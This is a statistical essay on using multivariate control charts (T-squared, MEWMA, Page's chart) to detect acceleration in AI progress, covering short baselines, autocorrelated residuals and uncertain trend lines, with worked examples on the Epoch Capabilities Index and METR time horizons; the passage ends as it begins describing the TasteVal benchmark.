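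If a very large shift occurs in the middle of this baseline, the ordinary T-squared approaches 0.95 in every quarter, so no alarm is possible. If the covariance is estimated from successive differences, T-squared approaches 9.5. But the mean still lies halfway between the old and new levels, so the user has to locate the shift and discard the quarters on one side of it, which may leave only ten of the 20.

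When nothing has changed, successive differences waste some information. For 20 vectors, an approximation by Sullivan and Woodall, quoted by Williams and colleagues, gives about 13 effective degrees of freedom instead of 19. Setting the limit is also harder because the distribution of T-squared depends on the vector's position in the baseline. The first and last vectors each enter one difference, and the others enter two. Williams and colleagues derived the largest value T-squared can take at each position and used simulations to fit a limit for each position.

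One example uses nine measurements on each of 30 items, with limits set to give a 5% chance of any false alarm in the whole baseline. The newer limit is 39.9 for the first and last items and about 29.2 for the rest, and no item exceeds it. An earlier approximation by Mason and Young sets a single limit of 15.6, which four items exceed. Since these are real data, nobody knows whether the four were abnormal, but in simulations Mason and Young's limit produced too many false alarms when the baseline was short.

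For baselines with more than *p*² + 3*p* vectors (10 for two series and 18 for three), Williams and colleagues recommend the ordinary chi-square limit, adjusted for the number of vectors checked. Their simulations started at 20 vectors, so the rule is untested for two series with 11 to 19. The limits are for checking the baseline itself, and monitoring new vectors with *S*<sub>D</sub> requires another simulation. Successive differences also require independent quarters, because they understate the variation in a series that changes slowly from quarter to quarter.

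Using successive differences does not help against a single extreme value. In the earlier example with nine zeros and one value *a*, the ordinary T-squared of *a* was 8.1. With successive differences it is 7.3, because *a* enters two of the nine differences.

Robust estimators handle outliers better. The best known, the minimum covariance determinant, estimates the mean and covariance from the most tightly clustered subset of vectors, defined as the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. A second step usually adds back vectors close enough to that cluster. Polat (2021), in *Robust Hotelling T2 control chart using adaptive reweighted minimum covariance determinant estimator*, uses the data to set the cut-off distance for this step. Polat's chart detected outliers better than the classical chart and had better false-alarm rates than a chart based on the minimum covariance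 determinant alone.

Robust estimates also need data. Polat keeps three-quarters of the vectors in the first step, which would leave seven from a baseline of ten. Cabana and Lillo combined shrinkage with medians and simulated 10,000 baselines for each combination of sizes, starting at 20 vectors. For two series and a false-alarm rate of 1%, their formula gives a limit of 25.2 with 20 baseline vectors and 16.5 with 50, compared with exact limits of 13.3 and 10.6 for the ordinary estimates. With 20 clean vectors, the robust chart would miss many shifts that the ordinary one detects.

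For a short AI baseline, it may be better to check the vectors one by one and look for the cause of any odd value than to rely on a robust estimator. Strong releases are part of normal progress, and if the estimator discards one, the next will look like a change.

### Baselines of 10, 20 and 50 vectors

The table applies to two or three series with one vector per quarter. At that rate, ten vectors take two and a half years to collect and fifty take twelve and a half.

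| Remedy | 10 vectors | 20 vectors | 50 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact T-squared limit | Valid, but detects only very large shifts | Usable for large shifts | Usable at a moderate cost |
| Limit with a 90% guarantee | Usable only with an assumed distribution; very wide | Usable with an assumed distribution | Tested on Page's chart, with a small cost |
| Shrinkage | Needs a simulated limit; gain uncertain | Small gain at best | Little reason to use it |
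| Weighted sum fixed in advance | Best choice for a general acceleration | Best choice for a general acceleration | Still better than T-squared for this purpose |
| Self-starting chart | Absorbs a change that comes soon | Usable, with a delay | Close to a fixed baseline |
| Successive differences, to check the baseline | No tested limits | Usable | Usable |
| Robust estimator | Too few vectors | Very high limit | Usable if outliers are likely |

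With ten vectors, T-squared is useful for little except detecting gross disagreements between the series. A weighted sum is much better. Ignoring the error in the mean, a one-sided limit of 3.8 estimated standard deviations ensures that 90% of such charts have an ARL of at least 200 quarters. The median chart then detects a shift of length 3 in 26% of quarters, compared with 41% for 20 vectors and 52% for 50. Anyone who plans to announce an acceleration at the first alarm should probably accept the slower detection, while someone who treats an alarm only as a reason to look more closely can use the exact limit.

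## Residuals that are linked over time and trend lines that are uncertain

The limits so far assume that successive residual vectors are independent and scatter around a constant mean. AI residuals probably violate both assumptions. A record score stands until another model beats it, so one quarter above trend makes another more likely. The residuals are also measured from a trend line that the user fits to a few past quarters and extends beyond them, so their mean may drift.

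### When each residual keeps part of the last one

The simplest model of this link, called serial correlation or autocorrelation, is

$$r_t=\phi\,r_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t ,$$

where *r* is a residual, φ is the share of it that carries over, and ε is new, independent noise. If φ = 0.5, a residual of +2 leads on average to +1 in the next quarter and +0.5 in the one after. Residuals *k* quarters apart have a correlation of φᵏ.

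Charts with memory suffer most, because neighbouring residuals no longer cancel when the chart averages them. In the MEWMA, the residual from *j* quarters ago has the weight λ(1−λ)ʲ. Two residuals *k* quarters apart now add a covariance proportional to φᵏ(1−λ)ᵏ. Summing these terms over all pairs gives another geometric series, and the long-run variance of the average becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}\cdot\frac{1+\phi(1-\lambda)}{1-\phi(1-\lambda)}$$

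times the variance of a single residual. The first fraction is the one that the standard chart uses. For φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the second is 1.45/0.55, or 2.6. If all the series share the same φ, the whole covariance matrix of the average is 2.6 times what the chart assumes.

With two series and the usual limit of 8.65, the MEWMA statistic would then be above the limit in 19% of quarters in the long run, compared with 1.3% for independent residuals. A CUSUM has the same problem, because over many quarters the variance of a plain sum of residuals grows (1+φ)/(1−φ) times as fast as for independent ones, or three times as fast for φ = 0.5.

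The T-squared chart uses one quarter at a time, so links between residuals over time affect it much less if the user knows the residuals' covariance matrix. With two series, T-squared still has a 0.5% chance of exceeding 10.6 in any given quarter. But the false alarms cluster. With φ = 0.5, the chance of an alarm in the quarter after a false alarm is about 6.5%. Someone who treats two alarms in a row as confirmation would be overconfident, because the residuals that caused the first alarm partly carry over into the next quarter.

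Serial correlation is a bigger problem when the user has to estimate the matrix, because correlated quarters contain less information than independent ones. For φ = 0.5, 20 quarters give an estimate of the mean about as precise as 7 independent quarters would, and estimates of the variances about as precise as 12 would.

A short baseline also hides the problem. When the user fits a line to ten quarters, the line follows the slow swings in the residuals and removes much of them. The estimated residual variance averages 69% of its true value, which makes later quarters look more unusual than they are. The estimated correlation between neighbouring residuals averages about 0.1 instead of 0.5, so a user who checks for serial correlation would usually miss it.

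### What simulations of T-squared found

Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2015), in *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Hotelling T2 Control Chart*, simulated series from the multivariate version of this model, in which a matrix Φ replaces φ and each series can also depend on the others' previous values. They used 500 baseline observations and aimed for one false alarm in 370. Most of their cases had two series, with carry-over shares from −0.95 to 0.95 and correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 between the new noise in the two series.

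With the ordinary covariance matrix and the usual limit, the two-series charts gave fewer false alarms than intended. The ARL without a change was 429 when one series also depended on the last value of the other, and 423 when each depended on the other. By contrast, Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues found that false alarms become much more frequent as the dependence grows. The results probably differ because Vanhatalo and Kulahci estimated the covariance matrix from the linked data, so it included the extra variation, while Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues tested a chart designed for independent data. With φ = 0.7, for example, the mean of three consecutive observations has 2.26 times the variance it would have if they were independent.

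The covariance estimate from successive differences, which helps to find shifts hidden in a baseline, is too small when φ is positive, because neighbouring residuals are then similar and differ little. For φ = 0.5 the estimate averages half the true variance, which doubles T-squared. In Vanhatalo and Kulahci's example with five series, the ARL without a change was 10 instead of 370, and at φ = 0.95 it was 1. A user who sees signs of serial correlation should therefore avoid this estimate.

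The obvious alternative is to chart the one-step forecast errors, *r*ₜ − φ*r*ₜ₋₁, which are independent if the model is right. The next table compares a chart of these errors with a chart of the original values, using five series and the ordinary covariance matrix. Shifts are in standard deviations of each series, and each entry is an ARL from 1,000 simulations.

| Change | φ = 0.5, direct | φ = 0.5, forecast errors | φ = 0.95, direct | φ = 0.95, forecast errors |
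|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 349 | 382 | 202 | 393 |
| One series +1 | 32 | 111 | 56 | 13 |
| Three related series +1 | 81 | 195 | 92 | 155 |

After a lasting shift, the first forecast error contains the whole shift, because the forecast is still based on the old level. Later forecasts include a share φ of the shift, so later errors contain only 1 − φ of it. For φ = 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation in the series raises the first error by 1.15 standard deviations of the error, and later errors by 0.58. For φ = 0.95, the increases are 3.2 and 0.16, so the chart either detects the shift at once or takes a very long time to detect it.

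Which chart detects a shift sooner also depends on the shift's direction. In one of the two-series cases, each series kept 0.2 of its own last value and took 0.5 of the other's. The forecast-error chart took 10 readings to detect a rise of half a standard deviation in one series, while the direct chart took 24. When both series rose by one standard deviation, the forecast-error chart took 240 readings and the direct chart 97. The sum of these two series keeps 0.7 of its last value, so the forecast errors contain only 30% of a joint rise. The difference between the series is multiplied by −0.3 at each reading, so the errors contain 130% of a lasting gap.

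Vanhatalo and Kulahci judge the forecast-error chart best overall for two series, but it performs poorly when both series rise equally, as they would in a general acceleration in AI. They calculated the forecasts from the true model, so their results are a best case.

Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues likewise assume a known model, and they prefer the direct chart. They monitor averages of small samples, adjusting the covariance matrix for the dependence within each sample. With φ = 0.7, noise correlated at 0.9 and samples of three, the direct chart took 95.4 samples to detect an equal rise in two series, and the forecast-error chart took 227.9. When both charts ran on the same data, the direct one signalled first 67.7% of the time and the other 27.4%. However, the study assumes that successive samples are independent. Quarterly AI series have one vector per quarter, and successive vectors are linked,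 so these delays do not apply to them directly.

### Extending the trend line

A trend line has two estimated numbers, its level and its slope, and the error in the slope matters more the further the user extends the line. If the residuals are independent, the variance of a new observation around a line fitted to *m* past points is the residual variance multiplied by

$$g_t=1+\frac1m+\frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i(t_i-\bar t)^2}.$$

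The 1 comes from the scatter of the new observation, 1/*m* from the error in the level, and the last term from the error in the slope. That last term grows with the square of the time between the new observation and *t̄*, the middle of the baseline.

The same factor applies to every series if they share the same dates. The corrected T-squared is therefore

$$T_t^2=\frac{\mathbf r_t'\,S^{-1}\,\mathbf r_t}{g_t},$$

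where *S* is the sum of the products of the baseline residuals divided by ν = *m* − 2, because each line uses up two degrees of freedom. Helwig (2017), in *Multivariate Linear Regression*, gives the distribution of this statistic for any number of predictors. For *p* series and a straight line it is

$$\frac{p\,\nu}{\nu-p+1}\,F_{p,\;\nu-p+1}.$$

For residuals from fitted trend lines, this T-squared limit replaces the one based on the F distribution for a constant mean. For two series, the limit is ν(α^(−2/(ν−1)) − 1), where α is the false-alarm rate and ν is the number of baseline quarters minus two. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the limit is 28.4 for ten baseline quarters, 15.6 for twenty and 12.1 for fifty.

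The table shows the rates, averaged over all possible baselines, when a user sets these limits but forgets to divide by *g*.

| Baseline quarters | *g*, 1 quarter ahead | *g*, 8 ahead | *g*, 20 ahead | False-alarm rate, 1 ahead | 8 ahead | 20 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.47 | 2.99 | 8.38 | 1.4% | 6.5% | 29% |
| 20 | 1.22 | 1.51 | 2.36 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% |
| 50 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.21 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

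Suppose the baseline has ten quarters and, eight quarters later, the index is 5.5 estimated standard deviations above its line and the horizon is 5.0 above its own. With an estimated correlation of 0.7, the uncorrected T-squared is 32.8, which is above 28.4. Dividing by 2.99 gives 11.0, and if nothing has changed, the chance of a value at least that large is about 5%. Two residuals of about five standard deviations are therefore not overwhelming evidence of a change, because a line fitted to ten quarters could easily be that far off after two more years.

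The correction gives the right average false-alarm rate for each quarter, but it does not make the quarters independent. Every later residual contains the same slope error, so an alarm in one quarter still makes an alarm in the next more likely.

### A ramp with no change in the world

A constant error in the trend line's slope adds a steadily growing amount to later residuals, a pattern statisticians call a ramp. A chart that accumulates residuals will eventually raise an alarm over the ramp, however small the slope error is.

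For a baseline of ten quarters with independent residuals, the standard error of the slope is 0.11 residual standard deviations per quarter. The next table shows the effect on Page's chart (*k* = 0.5, limit 3.5) if the fitted slope is one standard error too low. The calculation leaves out the scatter and assumes that the fitted level at the middle of the baseline is right.

| Baseline quarters | Standard error of the slope, per quarter | Residual one quarter after the baseline | Page's chart signals in quarter |
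|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.110 | 0.61 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.039 | 0.41 | 17 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.25 | 53 |

About one baseline in six gives a slope too low by at least this much. With ten quarters, one user in six would therefore get a false alarm within two years, even without ordinary scatter. If the fitted slope is too high, the ramp points downwards and can hide a real acceleration.

Serial correlation makes this worse. With φ = 0.5 and ten quarters, the true standard error of the slope is about 0.15, but software using the usual formula reports about 0.09 because it underestimates the residual variance.

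Several series rising together is not independent confirmation either. Helwig shows that errors in the fitted slopes of two series have the same correlation as the residuals. If that correlation is 0.7 and the index's line is too flat by one standard error, the horizon's line is on average too flat by 0.7 standard errors. Both residuals would then climb, as they would in a general acceleration.

### A ramp from a real acceleration

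A real acceleration also produces a ramp, so the published delays for lasting jumps do not apply to it directly. The next table shows the quarter in which each chart would signal for a single series without scatter, assuming that the trend line is correct and the trend steepens just as monitoring begins.

| Growth of the residual per quarter, in standard deviations | Single-quarter chart, limit 2.58 | Page's chart |
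|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 13 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 13 |

Halving the ramp doubles the delay of the single-quarter chart but lengthens the delay of Page's chart by less. Page's chart therefore helps most with slight accelerations, but these are also the easiest to mistake for an error in the estimated slope. With a ten-quarter baseline, a ramp of 0.1 per quarter is less than one standard error of the slope.

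The two ramps differ in shape. A real acceleration bends the series at some date, after which the residuals rise from zero. With a slope error the series doesn't bend, and the residuals after the baseline lie on a line that, extended back, crosses zero near the middle of the baseline. They are therefore already about half a standard deviation from zero when a ten-quarter baseline ends, but an offset that small is hard to see in a few noisy quarters.

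A more direct test is to fit a separate line to the later quarters and compare the slopes. Its power is limited because the baseline slope remains just as uncertain however long the user waits. If the test requires a difference of 2.58 standard errors, a ten-quarter baseline can't reliably establish a change smaller than 0.28 standard deviations per quarter. With a residual standard deviation of 1.2 points on the ECI, that minimum is about 1.4 points a year. An acceleration from 14 to 15 points a year would therefore be too small to establish reliably. An acceleration from 14 to 17 would meet the test's requirement after about seven quarters if the later slope came out exactly as expected. A 20-quarter baseline lowers the minimum to about half a point a year.

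This test requires a date for the bend, and an analyst who picks the date that makes the bend look largest needs a higher threshold.

### Forecast errors and refitted lines

The two main approaches in ISO's *Control charts* (2020), an international standard for serially correlated processes, are to chart the errors of a fitted model and to adjust the limits of an existing chart. Zhang notes in *Comparisons of Control Charts for Autocorrelated Data* that charting model errors works for any autocorrelated data, but it takes modelling effort and is sometimes worse at detecting changes than an ordinary chart or an EWMA.

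Using forecast errors removes the serial correlation but not the trend problem. If a residual grows by *b* per quarter, its forecast error under the simple model grows by (1 − φ)*b*. The error grows more slowly than the residual, but it still grows, whether the actual trend has changed or the fitted line is wrong.

Other models let the level change over time. *Real-time covariance estimation for the local level model* (Triantafyllopoulos, 2018) treats each observation as a slowly wandering level plus noise. After each observation, the model adjusts its estimate of the level by a fraction of the latest forecast error and updates the covariance matrix. The method did well in simulations with 10 to 100 series, but each series had at least 100 observations, equivalent to 25 years of quarterly data.

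Such a model gradually absorbs a change. If it moves the level by 30% of each error, a lasting jump of one standard deviation leaves an error of 1 in the first quarter, 0.7 in the second and 0.24 in the fifth. A ramp of 0.2 per quarter produces errors that settle at 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. An accumulating chart could still detect errors of that size, but T-squared would probably miss them. If the model also updates its slope, it eventually absorbs the ramp too.

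Refitting the trend line every quarter has a similar effect. Suppose the baseline has ten quarters and the trend then steepens by 0.2 standard deviations per quarter, roughly a change from 14 to 15 ECI points a year. The table shows the next quarter's error, ignoring scatter, both when the user keeps the old line and when the user refits it to all the data so far.

| Quarters since the trend steepened | Error, old line | Error, refitted line |
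|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 2.6 | 0.51 |

The error from the refitted line never gets much above half a standard deviation, and Page's allowance of 0.5 removes nearly all of that. The chart therefore accumulates little, even though progress has permanently accelerated.

Keeping the old line preserves both the evidence of a real change and the error in the original slope. For a short baseline, it is probably better to keep the line fixed while monitoring, divide T-squared by *g*, and refit only after deciding that no change has occurred. An accumulating chart on a fixed line needs a limit that allows for the slope error. It should also have an end date, because the effect of that error grows over time and will eventually push the chart past any limit.

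### Limits for linked residuals

If the user knows φ, the simplest adjustment is to use the correct variance in the chart. *SPC Charts for Detecting Shifts in Variance with Autocorrelated Data* (Zhang and Pintar, 2013) illustrates this with an EWMA of a simulated series with φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2. The EWMA has a standard deviation of 0.51, whereas the formula for independent data gives 0.33, so limits at three standard deviations are ±1.53 instead of ±1.0. For the MEWMA with λ = 0.1, the equivalent adjustment is to divide the statistic by 2.6 or raise the limit from 8.65 to about 23.

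A block bootstrap does not require a value for φ. It joins randomly drawn runs of consecutive observations into an artificial series, which preserves the link between neighbours within each run. For their bridge chart, Maes and colleagues drew blocks of three days, ran the MEWMA on 100,000 artificial series, and searched for the limit at which the average time to an alarm was 500 days.

Blocks of three preserve only part of the dependence, because the link breaks wherever two blocks meet. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the true variance of the weighted average is 2.6 times its variance for independent data. Artificial series built from blocks of three would give a factor of 1.7, and blocks of ten would give 2.3. Short blocks may be enough when dependence is weak and λ is 0.4, as in the bridge chart, but a MEWMA with a small λ needs longer ones. A ten-quarter baseline contains only eight overlapping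 blocks of three and one block of ten, so the method is of little use there.

Adjusting T-squared limits by simulation can still produce too many false alarms. Vanhatalo and Kulahci simulated runs of 500 observations and set the limit so that a target share of the runs would exceed it at least once, but they calculated that share as if the observations were independent. With five series and φ = 0.95, the resulting chart had an ARL of 89 instead of the intended 370.

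For a short AI baseline, simulating from an assumed model is more practical. The user picks a value of φ, generates many artificial baselines with no change in trend, fits a line and a covariance matrix to each, and continues each series through the planned monitoring period. The limit is the value that the chart's statistic exceeds in, say, 10% of these runs. This limit accounts for the serial correlation, the slope error and the error in *S* together. Because ten quarters are too few to estimate φ well, the user should repeat the simulation for several values, such as 0, 0.3 and 0.5. An alarm that occurs only with the limit for φ = 0 is weak evidence of a change in trend.

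## A calculation on real AI series

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures of AI progress, but tested each one separately. A joint chart of AI series is therefore best treated as an illustration of the method, not as an established way to track AI. The calculation below uses public figures, and the first difficulty is that there are few of them.

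### Seven systems for three series

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined the public record of 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Of these, 43 have an estimate of training compute and 26 have a METR horizon, but only seven have both. The overlap is small because all 35 open-weight systems have a compute figure but no horizon, while developers of closed models rarely disclose compute. The sample is not a complete list of releases, so a few more systems with both figures may exist.

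Suppose an analyst charts the index, the horizon and compute for those seven systems. Each trend line uses up two degrees of freedom, which leaves ν = 5 for the covariance matrix. With *p* series and residuals from fitted lines, the inverse of *S* is too large by an average factor of

$$\frac{\nu}{\nu-p-1}=\frac{5}{5-3-1}=5 .$$

T-squared for an ordinary new system would then average 15, even after the correction for the uncertain trend lines. That average is above the chi-square limit of 11.3 for a 1% false-alarm rate, and about 26% of ordinary systems would raise an alarm. The exact limit is about 147, and a chart using it would miss almost any real change.

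The chart would also have almost nothing to monitor. None of the closed models from 2026 in Costa's sample has a compute estimate, so none could supply a new residual vector. If an analyst filled the gaps with guesses, the chart would partly track how the analyst made them. Costa also warns that the gaps are unlikely to be random, since disclosure depends on the developer and the date.

### Two series and eight baseline models

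Dropping compute leaves the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's 50% horizon. Eight well-known models released between March 2023 and August 2025 have values for both and can serve as the baseline. The index scores come from a single edition of Epoch AI's data. The horizons are METR's estimates on version 1.1 of its task suite, which has 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 121 for o3 and 214 for GPT-5, and the other five values are rounded to the nearest minute.

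Least-squares lines through the eight index scores and the base-2 logarithms of the eight horizons give these residuals:

| Model | Release | ECI | Horizon, minutes | Index residual, points | Horizon residual, doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.19 | 3.5 | +6.3 | +1.54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.61 | 3 | −4.6 | −1.68 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 | 6 | −4.4 | −0.94 |
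| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.00 | 11 | −4.4 | −0.35 |
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | 135.77 | 19 | −1.3 | −0.21 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 38 | +2.6 | +0.06 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 121 | +3.2 | +0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 214 | +2.6 | +0.77 |

The index line rises by 11.4 points a year. The horizon line rises by 2.79 doublings a year, or one doubling every 131 days, the same figure METR gives for its trend since 2023.

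Dividing the sums of squares and products by ν = 8 − 2 = 6 gives the covariance matrix:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}20.9 & 4.69\\ 4.69 & 1.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The standard deviations are 4.6 points and 1.12 doublings, and the correlation is 0.92.

### Testing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Its index score is 154.98, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives its horizon as 11 hours 59 minutes. The two trend lines give 153.1 points and 5 hours 28 minutes for that date. The model is therefore 1.9 points (0.42 standard deviations) above the index trend and 1.13 doublings (1.01 standard deviations) above the horizon trend.

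The formula for two series turns these into

$$\frac{0.42^2-2(0.92)(0.42)(1.01)+1.01^2}{1-0.92^2}\approx 2.7 .$$

(The result comes from unrounded values.) The trend lines are themselves uncertain, and the model lies well beyond the middle of the baseline, so this number has to be divided by

$$g=1+\frac18+0.59=1.72 .$$

T-squared is therefore about 1.6. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the exact limit is 31.9 and the chi-square limit is 9.2, so neither gives an alarm. If both trends had continued, the chance of a T-squared value of at least 1.6 would be about 56%.

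The choice of limit still matters for the next model. An analyst who used a limit of 9.2 would raise a false alarm for about 10% of models like this one, instead of 1%. If the analyst also forgot to divide by *g*, the rate would rise to 20%.

Opus 4.6 isn't an exception among the newer models. The same baseline gives these values for five models that have both an index score and a horizon:

| Model | Release | Index residual | Horizon residual | T-squared |
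|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | −0.8 | +0.52 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | +2.0 | +0.69 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | +1.9 | +1.13 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | +1.1 | −0.01 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | +2.5 | −0.15 | 1.7 |

With no change in trend, T-squared should average 4, and half of all models should exceed 1.9. All five models are below 1.9. Their values are not independent because they share one baseline, but such consistently low values suggest that *S* is too large.

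A weighted sum of the two series, which is the better choice for detecting a general acceleration when the baseline is short, also gives no alarm. If five index points count as one doubling, the sum for Opus 4.6 is 1.5 doublings above trend. After correction for uncertainty in the trend, this is 0.58 estimated standard deviations, below the one-sided 1% limit of 3.14.

### An acceleration inside the baseline

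The baseline residuals are positive for GPT-4, negative for the next four models and positive for the last three. A single straight line fitted to the whole period leaves this pattern when growth speeds up partway through, and both series grew slowly until the middle of 2024 and quickly afterwards.

The chart treats the resulting gaps as ordinary scatter. The index residuals have a standard deviation of 4.6 points, compared with 1.2 for the thirteen record scores by reasoning models. The bend also produces much of the correlation, because both series bend at about the same time and so move away from their trend lines in the same direction. To raise an alarm at the 1% limit, a model released on the same day as Opus 4.6 would have to be 7.2 standard deviations above trend in both series. On the index, that is 33 points, or nearly three years of growth at the trend line's rate.

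GPT-4 came out more than a year before the other seven models, so it largely determines both slopes. The next table shows the calculation repeated, first without GPT-4 and then with all eight models but separate lines for the four older models and the four reasoning models.

| Baseline | SD, index | SD, horizon | Correlation | Opus 4.6, index | Opus 4.6, horizon | T-squared | Exact 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
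| Eight models, one line | 4.6 | 1.12 | 0.92 | +1.9 | +1.13 | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Without GPT-4, one line | 1.6 | 0.37 | 0.14 | −5.9 | −0.78 | 7.5 | 45.0 |
| Eight models, two lines | 1.4 | 0.63 | 0.56 | −3.7 | −0.40 | 2.5 | 82.2 |

None of the three versions gives an alarm, but their other results differ widely. Leaving out one model reduces the correlation from 0.92 to 0.14 and puts Opus 4.6 almost six points below the index trend instead of two points above it. An analyst who used the baseline without that model, forgot to divide by *g* and applied the chi-square limit would get a T-squared of 17.0 and could announce a slowdown.

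The two-line version fits the data best, but it estimates four trend parameters per series from eight models. That leaves ν = 4 and raises the limit to 82. Allowing for the bend removes it from the scatter, but the shorter effective baseline offsets most of the gain.

An analyst who started a chart in mid-2024, before the bend, would have had four of these models, which leaves ν = 2 and an exact 1% limit of about 20,000. T-squared would have stayed below the limit for o1-preview, then reached about 33,600 for o1, triggering an alarm.

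The alarm is weaker evidence than it looks. By chance, the four pairs of baseline residuals have a correlation of 0.999, so *S* shows almost no variation in one direction, and small changes in the data can greatly change T-squared. If GPT-4 Turbo's horizon were 3.4 minutes instead of 3, a change within rounding error, T-squared for o1 would triple. A plain chart of the index would have been nearly as informative. It gives a probability of about 1.2% for o1 with the same four models and doesn't require a correlation.

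Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's tasks is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which may also explain part of the bend in the horizon. The baseline models crossed that range between April and December 2024, when the horizon line bends. The index bends too, so the flat range can't be the whole explanation, but it could make the acceleration in the horizon look larger than it was.

### Errors in the horizon itself

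The residual of 1.13 doublings for Opus 4.6 is about as large as the uncertainty in METR's measurement. According to METR, the choice of tasks alone often leaves a model's time horizon uncertain by a factor of two, or one doubling, in either direction. The suite has about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and few of them are hard enough to test a strong model.

Some of METR's alternative estimates show how much a single data point can change. On the private tasks alone, which are most of the total, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because this excludes a handful of public research-engineering tasks on which the model did unusually well. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.) With the lower horizon, T-squared for Opus 4.6 is 0.1.

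METR also corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March 2026. An extra penalty term had made the fitted success curves too shallow, which raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. The correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%. The value for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the baseline values for GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5 do not. Undoing a 20% reduction would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of 15 hours and a T-squared of 3.2, which is still far below the limit.

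A longer horizon alone could not have raised the alarm within the range METR considers reliable. If the index stayed at 154.98, the horizon would need to reach about 71 hours for T-squared to exceed 31.9. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 1.1 suite. A horizon of 16 hours would give a T-squared of only 3.8.

The same page lists recent models for which METR had no horizon estimate, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR explains there that it doesn't aim to cover every release and gives priority to evaluations that bear on risks from autonomous AI. The models on a joint chart are therefore a selected subset, and their average residual could differ from that of all frontier models even if progress were steady.

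Changing the task suite can also distort the series. When METR replaced its first suite with version 1.1, the horizon of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Neither model had changed, but the gap between them grew by almost 1.3 doublings. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Costa fitted a line to seven systems with horizons from both suites and found that one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Adding a constant to the old values would therefore not make the series continuous. An analyst who joined the two suites without converting the values would add an artificial acceleration to the chart.

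### How Epoch AI found an acceleration

Most claims of an acceleration come from looking back over a whole series, not from monitoring new models. An analyst tests whether a bent line describes the series better than a straight one. Such a test can find a bend in the data that the chart treats as its baseline.

In April 2026, Epoch AI used this approach to test four series: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. One candidate was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others.

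A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured the curve's errors over the following six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. It then checked whether leaving out single observations, or blocks of them, changed the ranking.

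For the ECI, the horizon and the mathematics index, the pair of lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The conclusion held for four ways of preparing the data, including one that interpolates between record scores so that a burst of releases doesn't count as faster progress. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

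WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models tested on it get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. Also, only about a year of WeirdML data predates the reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration.

Epoch AI describes its check on the rankings as approximate and not a formal statistical test, so the check has no false-alarm rate to compare with the T-squared chart's 1%. The result is still much more convincing than a single alarm, because a change by a factor of two to three is large and this one lasted for more than a year.

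It is harder to say how much evidence the agreement between three measures adds. Suppose each of the four had a 5% chance of showing an acceleration by mistake. If the mistakes were independent, at least three would occur together about once in 2,100 cases. If one shared cause produced them all, they would occur together once in 20. The same models supply the data for all four series, so the actual rate must lie somewhere between these two.

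A joint analysis could narrow that range by estimating the correlation between residuals around the bent lines. The eight models above give a correlation of 0.56, but eight models are far too few to trust that estimate. The joint chart would be more useful for examining WeirdML. If WeirdML normally moves with the other three measures, then a rise in those three while WeirdML stays on trend breaks the usual relationship, and T-squared is good at detecting such breaks. Epoch AI noticed the same disagreement by comparing four separate results, but it could not say how unusual it was.

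### TasteVal and a break in the relation

The most recent of the formal tests, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), measures how well AI models design experiments and draw conclusions from the results. The model being tested chooses the experiments, and a second model, the same one in every run, writes the code and carries them out. Each of the eight tasks has a budget of 40 hours on one graphics processor, and the models are compared with 24 human experts.

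The main measure is the compute multiplier. If a model reaches an expert's score in 20 hours and the expert needed 40, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

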